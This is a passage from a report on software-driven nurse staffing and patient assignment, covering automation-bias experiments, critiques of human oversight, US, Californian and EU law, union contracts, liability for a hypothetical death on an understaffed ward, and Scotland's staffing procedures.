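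The researchers produced bad advice by having the program recommend the assignments it ranked lowest. Some were impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. Others were possible but poor, such as sending a patient who was recovering from an operation to triage. Each participant played four ten-minute sessions, two with good advice and two with bad, without being told which was which. A small robot spoke the advice in half of the sessions, and a computer spoke it in the other half.

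| Advice | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 364 | 47 |
| Bad | 47 | 371 |

Participants accepted 89 per cent of the good suggestions and 11 per cent of the bad ones. The robot and the computer had similar error rates.

This result is encouraging, but the errors were easier to catch than most errors on a ward would be, because anyone can see that a room is occupied. If half of the bad suggestions were impossible and participants rejected all of those, they accepted 22 per cent of the rest. All the advice in a session was also of the same quality, so a participant who spotted two absurd suggestions had good reason to distrust the next one. Real software mixes many sound recommendations with an occasional bad one.

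The experiment also suggests that people adjust slowly when the quality of advice changes. Participants who had just had two sessions of good advice accepted 9 of the next 51 bad suggestions from the computer. Participants who had received bad advice from the start accepted 4 of 60 in the second session. The counts are too small to be sure of the difference. If it is real, the risk of accepting bad advice is greatest when software has worked well for months and then goes wrong, perhaps because a ward has started taking different patients.

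### Errors that look plausible

Nurses did much worse when the advice was a percentage. Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review the vital signs and test results from ten past intensive care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants worked without help, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

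*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without help when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants' concern distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without help, they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A result 60 per cent better would widen the gap to 4.8 points, while one 120 per cent worse would reverse it to −0.6, so participants would worry slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

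Participants had the evidence to reject the misleading predictions, because they easily handled some of the same cases without help. Adding highlighted data to a prediction made no significant difference. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

A computed acuity score is more like this percentage than like an order to use an occupied room, because a score that is 20 per cent too low looks as reasonable as a correct one. However, the participants were mostly undergraduates judging patients from a screen, whereas a ward nurse can go and look at the patient. The experiment also included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show precisely how much experience helps.

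*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation that ChatGPT had drafted. The advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

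The participants accepted 84 per cent of the correct advice, so they weren't just guessing. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some seem to have had doubts and accepted the advice anyway. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which may make participants look more sceptical than they were. Diagnosing patients isn't most nurses' job, and many may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. A charge nurse judging whether a colleague can manage four particular patients has much more relevant experience.

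Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

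The harm was smaller in a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Participants interpreted each image before seeing the AI's opinion and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Forming an opinion first may have protected them, but the images, participants and software differed from those in the mammogram study.

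These experiments mostly test whether people accept wrong recommendations they are shown. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, distinguishes this from an error of omission, when someone fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Staffing software could cause many errors of omission. The Zurich model missed three-quarters of large increases in workload, usually by predicting little change, so a manager would have had to suspect a busy shift without any warning.

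### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting a correct recommendation. This matters more as the software improves, because more of its recommendations are correct.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are bad. At the Boston error rates, a reviewer would catch about 44 of the bad ones and reject about 109 of the 950 good ones. Most of her overrides would be mistakes, but the review would still do more good than harm if the benefit of catching a bad recommendation were at least two and a half times the harm of rejecting a good one. At the error rates in Choudhury and colleagues' study, she would catch 25 and reject about 156, so the benefit would have to be more than six times the harm.

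On a ward, rejecting a good assignment often does little harm. There may be dozens of ways to divide 20 patients that are nearly as good as the program's, and an experienced charge nurse will probably choose one of them. In Boston, some of the 47 rejections of "good" advice may have been reasonable disagreements with the seven nurses who trained the program. Rejecting a correct recommendation to add a fifth nurse does more harm because it leaves everyone on the shift with too much work.

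The error rates would also change with the quality of the software. Harvard D3 describes research by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI worked faster and delegated more to it, while those with visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application and checked its claims. If nurses behave similarly, a program that is right 95 per cent of the time would lead to fewer needless overrides than the calculation suggests, but reviewers would also miss more of its rare mistakes.

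### What managers' overrides show

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a company that sells car parts. Letting merchants override the software's stocking decisions reduced profitability by about 6 per cent overall. But their overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which past sales were a poor guide.

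The pattern may carry over to nurse staffing, although stocking car parts is very different from staffing a ward and profit is a poor measure of care. A manager probably has less to add to a forecast for an ordinary day than when something has changed or is missing from the data, such as a surgeon cancelling operations or a nurse being unable to work with a particular patient.

Hospital studies give little direct evidence about whether managers' overrides are good. In the emergency department pilot by Hu and colleagues, nursing leaders often had fewer nurses than recommended because they couldn't find enough, so the shortfalls don't show whether they agreed with the recommendation. Schlosser complained about HCA managers' edits but gave no comparison of results with and without them.

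A hospital could test whether overrides help by randomly choosing the shifts on which managers may change the software's recommendation. Managers would still need to be able to add a nurse on any shift if patients were in danger. The trial would therefore test ordinary edits, such as swapping two nurses or releasing a spare one, which are the edits whose value is hardest to judge.

### Language models and unequal assignments

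Hospitals could also ask a language model to suggest assignments. Choudhury and colleagues used one to write medical advice, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's wrong diagnoses. Neither study tested a model on staffing wards or assigning nurses to patients, so the results don't show how accurate or fair its assignments would be.

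Testing for bias would be fairly simple. Researchers could run the model on the same ward many times, changing only a nurse's name, and count how often that nurse got the patient who needed the most care. If the true rates were 50 per cent with one name and 60 per cent with another, about 390 runs with each name would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could also change a patient's ethnicity or disability and check whether the predicted hours changed. Some differences would be legitimate, such as assigning a Spanish-speaking nurse to a patient who speaks only Spanish, but it may not be legitimate to always give that nurse an extra patient for speaking Spanish.

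A charge nurse could hardly detect this kind of bias by reviewing assignments one at a time, because each might look reasonable. Over 13 shifts in a month, a nurse with a 60 per cent chance of getting the heaviest patient would get that patient about eight times, compared with six or seven at 50 per cent. Chance alone often produces a larger difference, so the pattern would emerge only from several months of records.

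### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they don't reliably distinguish good advice from bad. He also argues that the promise of oversight helps to legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. The official who chose the algorithm can then blame the worker who failed to overrule it.

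The argument applies to hospitals. Suppose software recommends four nurses for a ward that needs five, and the charge nurse accepts the recommendation on a busy evening. If a patient comes to harm, the hospital can point out that she had the power to object. The software will recommend four again the next day, and it would do so even if she had objected, because an override corrects one shift without changing the formula.

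Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could scrutinise and reject the plan. For a hospital, this would mean testing a forecast against patients' actual needs, then testing whether charge nurses catch its errors, before relying on either.

The best reply to his first criticism is that nurses often know more than the software. Participants in many experiments see much the same information as the algorithm, or less, whereas a charge nurse can walk down the corridor to learn more. The senior nurses Allen and colleagues observed corrected misleading figures by listening to staff on the wards. In Boston, removing the reviewers would have let through 371 more bad suggestions. A hospital that took away the power to override because people use it imperfectly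 would lose these corrections.

That is a convincing reason to let nurses override the software, but it doesn't answer Green's second criticism. A hospital that gives a charge nurse the final say still has to show that the forecast is sound. Otherwise, she has to correct the same fault every shift, with no extra time to do it.

### When review is likely to work

Reviewers need enough time to work out whether a recommendation is right. In Boston, participants responded about two seconds after the advice had finished, but many of the errors were obvious. Checking whether a nurse can manage four patients takes longer. The introduction to *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a 2026 simulation study, cites reviews that link over-reliance to complex tasks, mental load and the effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,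 also from 2026, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of time. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the two groups also saw different cases. The claim that time matters in nurse staffing is therefore an inference from other clinical work. Making recommendations easier to check may help as much as allowing more time. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. A charge nurse can check a list of tasks and minutes far more quickly than a single score such as 240.

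Reviewers need information independent of the software's answer, but tests of part of this condition have had discouraging results. The Ohio State participants had the patient's data and still followed misleading predictions, and adding explanations did not significantly help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

It would probably help more if the charge nurse formed a view before seeing the recommendation, for instance by asking each nurse how heavy their patients were. The radiography experiment is consistent with this, but it had no group that saw the AI's answer first. The benefit for nurse assignments is still an inference. Since most of the charge nurses in Meyers's survey already consult their colleagues, a hospital could test the idea by showing the software's suggestion before that conversation on some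 shifts and after it on others.

Every participant in the experiments could reject the advice with one click and without explaining themselves to a manager, so the experiments can't show how much the authority to override matters. Staff on a real ward can recognise an error and still be unable to correct it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a nurse who refused an AI-prompted treatment although the charge nurse insisted on it, and the dispute ended only when a physician stepped in. This is one case, and it concerns treatment rather than nurse allocation, but in the Black Book poll only 38 per cent of nurses felt safe overriding AI. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a 2026 review for nurse managers, recommends that nurses be able to override errors without fear of professional repercussions. This would probably lead to more corrections, but the review doesn't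 test whether it does.

Whether the charge nurse needs spare staff to fix a bad recommendation depends on the error. If Ann has too much work and Ben has time to spare, moving a patient solves the problem. If both have too much, arithmetic shows that she can't correct the shortage without another nurse, even if she recognises that the forecast was too low and has full authority to reject it.

The lack of spare staff may also discourage people from looking for errors. A manager who has repeatedly asked for a fifth nurse and never got one has little reason to keep checking the forecast. None of these experiments tested this, because rejecting advice in the simulations always had an effect.

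**Feedback on past decisions.** Reviewers need to find out when they were wrong to improve. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, but participants still accepted half of the wrong advice. Feedback wasn't enough by itself, at least over 21 cases. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so it doesn't show whether feedback helped.

Feedback on a ward is slower and much less clear. A charge nurse who accepts a bad assignment may never hear that it made a blood pressure check late, and if she rejects an assignment, nobody sees what it would have led to. If the shift is quiet after an override, she might have been right or just lucky. Most of the charge nurses Meyers interviewed had received no feedback on their latest assignment, so they were learning little about their own mistakes, let alone a program's.

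## Who is responsible for the assignment in law and contract

An American hospital that treats Medicare patients can't leave patient assignment entirely to software. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions of participation. One of these, 42 CFR 482.23(b), requires a registered nurse to assign each patient's nursing care to other nursing staff based on the patient's needs and the qualifications and competence of the nurses available. If a program only balances hours, a registered nurse must still account for these factors.

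The same regulation makes the director of nursing, who must also be a registered nurse, responsible for determining how many and what kinds of staff the hospital needs. The hospital must have "adequate numbers" of nurses, but the regulation contains no figure or formula. It also lets hospitals decide who writes the roster, so a central office like the one nurses describe at HCA could write it, provided the director remains responsible for the resulting staffing.

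It is less clear what counts as assigning. Suppose a program proposes a nurse for each of 20 patients and the charge nurse accepts the whole list with one click. The hospital would argue that a registered nurse made the assignment. An inspector could reply that she never judged the patients' needs or the nurses' competence, which the rule requires her to do. The answer might depend on whether she had time to read the list and permission to change it. Inspectors enforce the rule, and a hospital that keeps breaking it can lose its Medicare payments. Patients generally can't sue under it, though their lawyers may cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

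### California's ratios and classification systems

California has stricter rules. Section 70217 of Title 22, the state's hospital staffing regulation, sets a minimum ratio of nurses to patients for each type of unit, such as one to five on a general medical or surgical ward and one to two in intensive care. A hospital must also run a patient classification system and add staff above the minimum when patients need them.

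On the hypothetical ward with 20 patients and 50 hours of work, the ratio requires four nurses and the classification system requires five, so the hospital must provide five. If software scored the same patients at 40 hours, the hospital would appear to need only four. An error in the score can therefore leave the ward one nurse short of the legal requirement, and an inspector who checks the ratio by counting nurses and patients wouldn't notice.

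The regulation includes some protection against this. For every shift, the hospital must record the staffing level its system required, the actual level and the difference. A committee must review at least once a year whether the system measures patients' needs accurately, and at least half its members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. If the committee finds a fault, the hospital has 30 days to correct it. The hospital must also have a documented way for staff to comment on the system. Michael Kennedy in San Diego, who didn't know what a score of 240 meant, could have asked the committee.

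The classification must reflect a registered nurse's assessment of what each patient requires. Whether a computed acuity score does this is debatable, because no nurse rates the patient. A hospital could point out that nurses wrote most of the chart the program uses to calculate the score. A nurse could answer that the score doesn't reflect her assessment if she typed it as a comment the program ignores, or if the program hasn't imported it yet. The regulation is older than most of this software and doesn't resolve the question.

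### Outside device law and most discrimination rules

No federal agency has to check staffing software before a hospital buys it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Since 2016, federal law has excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility from that category, giving examples such as appointment schedules and business analytics. The law doesn't list nurse staffing as an example, but a program that forecasts hours or proposes a roster fits the description.

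The exclusion depends on the intended use of each function. If a vendor also sold its acuity score as a warning that a patient was about to deteriorate, the warning function could be a medical device and the staffing function not, even though both would show nurses the same number on the same screen.

A federal rule against discrimination, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", which hospitals use to support clinical decisions. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But when the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule in 2024, it explained that the rule does not cover staffing tools. The same score would therefore probably be covered when a nurse uses it to decide how often to check a patient, but probably not when a staffing office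 uses it.

The general ban on discrimination in health care still applies to both. If a model trained on recorded care gave less nursing time to patients who don't share the nurses' language, those patients might have a claim. But they would first have to discover the pattern, and this rule doesn't require the hospital to look for it in a staffing tool.

### Task allocation under the EU's AI Act

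The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by use. Point 4(b), on managing workers, covers systems intended to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", monitor and evaluate workers, or make decisions that affect the terms of their employment.

If a program divides patients among nurses by predicted hours of care and treats the nurses as interchangeable, it allocates tasks by patients' needs. On the natural reading of the law, that doesn't make it high-risk. But most useful programs also have to account for what each nurse is trained to do.

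Training and licences are the hardest inputs to classify. They could count as personal characteristics because they describe an individual, but a vendor would argue that they belong to the job, like a driving licence, and that the phrase refers to things such as temperament or age. Fatigue and working speed are more clearly personal characteristics, so the Taiwanese scheduler that assessed each nurse's capacity for work would very probably be high-risk in Europe. So would a program that assigned patients who needed more care to nurses who had coped well before.

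A scheduling program could also be high-risk if it determines how many nights or hours nurses work, and therefore what they earn. Even if it starts from a forecast of patients' needs, it arguably makes decisions that affect the terms of their employment. This argument is weaker for patient assignment, which normally doesn't change their pay or hours.

Vendors can avoid the Act's requirements in two other ways. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate people's performance at work. It also covers only AI, not programs that simply carry out rules written by people, so a points-based acuity score like Epic's might not qualify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also leave out some established optimisation methods. The Act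 could therefore cover a hospital's learned forecast but not the integer program that uses it to divide the patients.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias.

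Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system, monitor the system's performance, and suspend its use if the risk is serious enough. To the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Late charting on busy shifts, a practical problem for nurses, would then also be a legal problem for the hospital.

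"Support" arguably includes access to another nurse when the charge nurse finds that a score is too low, but it may mean only technical help and time for the review. No court has had the chance to decide.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must eventually make theirs comply. A European nurse who objects to an assignment before December 2027 has to rely on national employment law, data protection law and her contract.

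### California's 2026 bills

The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, backed two bills on AI in patient care in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, AB 1979, and vetoed the other, AB 2575, on 30 September.

AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff keep "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Facilities may not use AI to perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. The board listed Epic among the bill's opponents, and Kaiser Permanente and the California Hospital Association as opposed unless it was amended, but the list predates the final amendments.

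The July version defined decision support to include a score from an "automated decision system", and it covered decisions about the provision, timing or course of care. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the final law covers only an AI system that aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. An acuity score produced by adding up points may no longer qualify.

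It is doubtful whether the law covers even a score from a machine-learning model. The score helps a manager decide how many nurses to send, which affects how long patients wait, but the hospital can call that an administrative decision. Holland & Knight also report an exemption for administrative tools, such as those for scheduling and appointment reminders. "Scheduling" seems to mean booking patients rather than rostering nurses, because it is listed with appointment reminders, but a hospital could claim it covers both.

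Nurses have a better argument about patient assignment, because the Medicare rule reserves it for a registered nurse. Software that assigned patients with no nurse involved would arguably be performing that reserved function. The hospital's best answer would be that dividing up the work isn't a clinical function. The question will remain unsettled until a regulator or court decides a case.

Newsom also signed SB 503, which uses the same definition. From January 2027, developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce biased effects of decision support systems on patients' care. The law could require a check for unequal treatment, which the federal rule doesn't, but only if an acuity score counts as decision support.

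### The veto of AB 2575

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), in the version of 18 June, would have stopped employers from retaliating against a worker, such as a nurse, "based solely on" her override of a decision support system or her reliance on it, and would have let her complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. It would also have let staff ask for an inventory of the systems in use and a summary of how each one worked. Legislators seem to have dropped this right later, because the August title in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) no longer lists the part of the law that contained it.

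If a patient sued a developer or hospital over a harmful system, the bill would also have barred the defendant from arguing that a nurse's failure to override the system was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event so independent that it breaks the link between the defendant's mistake and the harm, freeing the defendant from liability.

Liz Ortega, the author of California's Assembly Bill 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers get the blame for the machine's mistakes if they follow it and risk retaliation if they override it. In *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), the California Hospital Association responded that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions" and that the bill would hold back useful technology. A coalition of doctors, hospitals and businesses also warned of "perverse liability incentives" in an earlier version, according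 to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Newsom supported the bill's aims but objected to putting the Labor Commissioner in charge of questions about clinical standards. According to Holland & Knight, he also considered the "solely based on" test impractical. The test might have disappointed nurses too, since an employer can usually find a second reason, such as lateness, to punish someone. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that the veto message doesn't discuss the liability provision, so we don't know whether Newsom opposed it.

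SB 947, California's new law on automated decisions at work, mostly does not regulate scheduling. From 1 July 2027, an employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based only on software output. A person has to corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the law and that the Chamber of Commerce found its definitions too broad.

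SB 947 therefore does not stop a hospital from using a program to give a nurse six shifts in a row without a manager reviewing them. If she refused the sixth shift and the program flagged her as unreliable, the hospital could not punish her based on the flag alone. The law also bans using such systems to retaliate against workers for exercising their rights, so a manager could not use a roster to punish a nurse for doing so.

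California's unions got seven of the nine AI bills they campaigned for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the labour federation, named health care as the area where they still had work to do.

### Contracts and a memo

Unions can negotiate terms that legislators have not enacted. The public accounts of these agreements are short and mostly come from the unions.

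| Hospital | Reported term | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Keck Medicine, Los Angeles | Only a registered nurse makes the final decision on hours of care | Whether the hospital must then provide those hours |
| UC Davis Health, Sacramento | The union can request a formal discussion before new technology arrives | Whether the union can stop or delay it |
| Several New York hospitals | Safeguards against AI in a three-year contract | Whether they protect jobs, clinical decisions or both |
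| Allegheny General, Pittsburgh | An agreement on AI to protect staffing ratios and clinical judgement | How a nurse would enforce it on a particular shift |

Keck's term is the most relevant to allocating nurses by predicted workload. The hospital's old classification system gave examples for each level of acuity, and nurses could add reasons for placing a patient higher. When Keck announced that it would switch to Clairvia, the nurses demanded to bargain and prepared a picket. Management then issued a memo reserving the final decision on nursing hours for a registered nurse, according to Hwang, who doesn't quote the memo.

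Allysha Shin, the intensive care nurse there, expected to use the memo to insist that a patient needed his own nurse, and it should help her win an argument about the score. But "a registered nurse" could also mean her manager, who may hold the same licence. A memo is usually easier to withdraw than a contract clause, and might be harder to take to arbitration, where an outsider settles the dispute.

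The contract at UC Davis can be used earlier. Scientific American reports that Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used it to question managers about a wearable monitor before it reached her unit. She asked how quickly nurses would have to respond to alerts and how well the device worked on different bodies, but got few clear answers. The hospital piloted the monitor anyway and abandoned it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage. The equivalent questions for an acuity tool would be which tasks earn points and how often the program reads the chart.

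Nurses at several New York hospitals won the new contract terms in a strike that began in January 2026 and lasted 41 days. Within months, a dispute began about what the terms mean. Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses who reviewed patients' records to show insurers that care was necessary. The union said that AI software had replaced them, in breach of the contract. Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and misleading, and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork (Thubron, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*).

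These 12 nurses didn't assign patients, so the dispute won't directly determine who controls an acuity score, but it shows how much depends on a contract's definitions. If the safeguards cover only clinical tools, a hospital can try to call a program administrative, as it might with staffing software. Thubron doesn't quote the clause, though each side's claim depends on its wording.

Allegheny General's nurses ratified their contract on 26 October 2026, and it runs until 13 October 2029. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) lists the hospital's first agreement on AI among the contract's terms. The hospital's owner welcomed the contract, but its statement mentioned only wages and benefits.

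The negotiations were partly about the union's demand that staffing follow the actual number of patients instead of the projected number. The hospital had budgeted for 395 patients a day in 2024 and 417 in 2026, and the union said admissions had exceeded the projections, according to CBS News' *Allegheny General Hospital nurses vote to authorize strike, plan informational picket* (2026). The union says the new contract raises staffing levels across the hospital's units. Higher staffing could help a nurse with too many patients more than a clause about her right to disagree with an AI score, because it gives her more colleagues.

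### Objecting to an unsafe assignment

A nurse who thinks an assignment is unsafe usually tells the charge nurse first, then a manager. Many unions also provide a form called an assignment despite objection. The nurse records on it the number of patients, what they need, whom she told and what that person did, and then takes the patients. The form shows that the hospital knew about the problem. It doesn't transfer all responsibility to the hospital, and she still has to give the best care she can.

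Refusing the assignment is riskier for the nurse. Her employer may treat it as insubordination. If she accepts the patients and then leaves without arranging for someone else to take over, a state nursing board may discipline her for abandonment. The board is less likely to consider it abandonment if she refuses before accepting them, but the patients still need a nurse.

Texas has a more formal procedure, called safe harbor. A nurse who believes an assignment would make her violate her duty to a patient can ask for a review by other nurses. If she makes the request in good faith and at the right time, neither her employer nor the state board may punish her for it. Scottish law also sets out a procedure for raising such risks.

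California already protects some objections without AB 2575. Under section 1278.5 of its Health and Safety Code, a hospital may not retaliate against a nurse who complains about unsafe care or conditions. If managers who know about her complaint punish her within 120 days of it, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital shows otherwise. This should cover a nurse who writes that a patient's score is too low and the ward is unsafe, but protection is much less certain for a nurse who only clicks "reject", because she has made no complaint.

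Federal law protects private hospital employees who act together over working conditions, but it does not protect supervisors. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the National Labor Relations Board decided that some charge nurses at a Michigan hospital were supervisors because they used independent judgement to match nurses with patients. The board added that assigning work solely to equalise workloads would be routine and would not count as independent judgement.

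A charge nurse who always accepts the program's even split might therefore keep her protection, while one who regularly overrides it for good clinical reasons looks more like a supervisor and could lose it. The board hasn't had to apply this reasoning to assignment software, and a hospital would need evidence of what she does on her shifts. Still, the risk of losing protection could discourage her from overriding the program, even though hospitals describe her as the safeguard.

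### A low score, an objection and a death

Suppose a Californian surgical ward has 20 patients one night. The software estimates 40 hours of work and recommends four nurses, which also satisfies the state's staffing ratio. One patient returned from surgery that afternoon, and his latest observations reached the chart too late for the software to include them. His nurse says he needs checking every half-hour and that she can't do this with four other patients. The charge nurse asks for a fifth nurse, but the manager refuses because of the software's estimate. The patient's nurse files a written objection and takes all five patients. At one in the morning, the surgical patient starts bleeding internally. His nurse is busy with another patient and doesn't find him until three, and he dies.

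His family would have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure probably caused his death. Studies of staffing won't prove the second part. If short staffing raises the risk of death by 2 per cent, then of every 102 deaths on short-staffed shifts, about two are due to the shortage, so the chance that it caused this one is also about 2 per cent. The shortage would have to at least double the risk to be the probable cause. The family needs evidence about this patient, such as the missed checks, the time his blood pressure fell, and a surgeon's opinion that an operation at half past one would have saved him.

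**The hospital** bears the most responsibility. It employs the manager and the nurse, so it is normally liable for their negligence, and it has its own duty to provide adequate staff. Meeting the ratio doesn't excuse it because the ratio is a minimum. The family could argue that a score without the afternoon's observations didn't reflect a registered nurse's assessment, as Title 22 requires. If the written objection was filed at nine, it shows that the hospital knew of the danger six hours before the death. The hospital's best defence is that no fifth nurse was available anywhere, or that one wouldn't have arrived in time.

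**The manager** relied on the software's score despite a warning from someone who had seen the patient. That could be negligence, especially if she could have moved a nurse from a quieter ward. If she is a nurse herself, the state board could investigate her. Her position would be stronger if she had called every available nurse and recorded the result than if she had simply repeated the score. If a superior had ordered her not to exceed the software's figure, much of the blame would shift to that person.

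**The nurse** has good evidence that she recognised the risk. Her lawyers would still have to show what she did next, such as whether she checked the patient first, asked a colleague to watch her other patients, or called the surgeon when nobody came to help. California expects nurses to act as their patients' advocates, so an objection at the start of the shift may not be enough if he was plainly getting worse at midnight. Her employer would normally pay any damages, and California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs, but her employer can't take her place before the nursing board. National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* warns that nurses' licences "may be on the line" for a model's errors.

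**The vendor** could be liable if it knew that late observations made scores too low and didn't warn the hospital, or if the program dropped data that it should have used. It would probably answer that it sold a tool for planning staff numbers, that the hospital chose the settings, and that staff were free to ignore the score. American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product, which affects whether the family must prove carelessness or only a defect. The vendor's contract with the hospital may also limit what it pays the hospital, though that wouldn't necessarily bind the family. The vendor couldn't argue that the AI system caused the harm autonomously, because the California Legislature notes that existing law rules out that defence.

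The nurse's objection makes it hard for the vendor or the hospital to argue that she failed to override the score. AB 2575 would have mattered more if nobody had objected. Suppose that nobody had, and that a jury put the family's loss at $1 million and attributed 60 per cent of the fault to the hospital, 30 per cent to the vendor and 10 per cent to the nurse. Leaving aside the rules on who can be made to pay someone else's share, the vendor would owe $300,000. If the court instead accepted the nurse's failure to override as a superseding cause, the vendor would owe nothing. The bill would have ruled out the superseding-cause result but still allowed the jury to divide the fault, because it permitted evidence about other people's fault.

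Even without the bill, the superseding-cause argument might fail. Courts usually ask whether the later event was foreseeable, and the experiments on automation bias make it very foreseeable that a busy nurse will accept a plausible score. Even if it fails, the argument can still help a defendant by prolonging the lawsuit and reducing the settlement.

In the European Union, a family in a similar position might have an easier claim against the vendor. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The family would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the vendor was careless. A court can presume some of what the family must prove if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manager's refusal would still complicate the question of cause.

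Wherever the case is heard, the family needs to know what the manager saw that night. If the program later added the missing observations and replaced the old score, the record could show a higher score that nobody had at the time. California requires hospitals to keep records of which nurses had which patients for at least a year. A family there usually has a year to sue after discovering the negligence, up to a limit of three years after the injury. A family that learns of the dispute late could therefore find that the hospital has already deleted the assignment.

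## How a hospital can supervise an allocation system

A right to object helps a nurse only if someone acts on what she reports. The Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019 is meant to ensure this. Since 1 April 2024, it has required NHS boards, the public bodies that run Scottish hospitals, to assess staffing risks in real time and respond to them. Boards must also combine a workload tool with nurses' judgement when they decide how many nurses to employ. Most of the law's steps would suit a hospital that forecasts workload with software, although the law isn't about AI.

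### Scotland's two procedures

The first procedure, the common staffing method, sets a ward's normal staffing. Boards must use it at least once every financial year under the *National Health Service (Common Staffing Method) (Scotland) Regulations 2024*. Staff enter data into a workload tool, normally for two weeks, and the tool calculates how many posts the ward needs. Nurses separately record how many staff they think the ward needs, and the board compares the two figures. The Scottish Government's statutory guidance, *Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019*, lists other factors to consider, including vacancies, skills, the quality of care, comments from patients and staff, and shortages the ward has reported during the year. The board then decides whether to change the ward's staffing or the way it provides care.

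With only two weeks of data, there is good reason not to rely on the tool's figure alone. Griffiths and colleagues' English figures imply a confidence interval about 3.5 WTE wide for 14 days of ratings, though this is only a rough guide for Scotland, which uses different tools.

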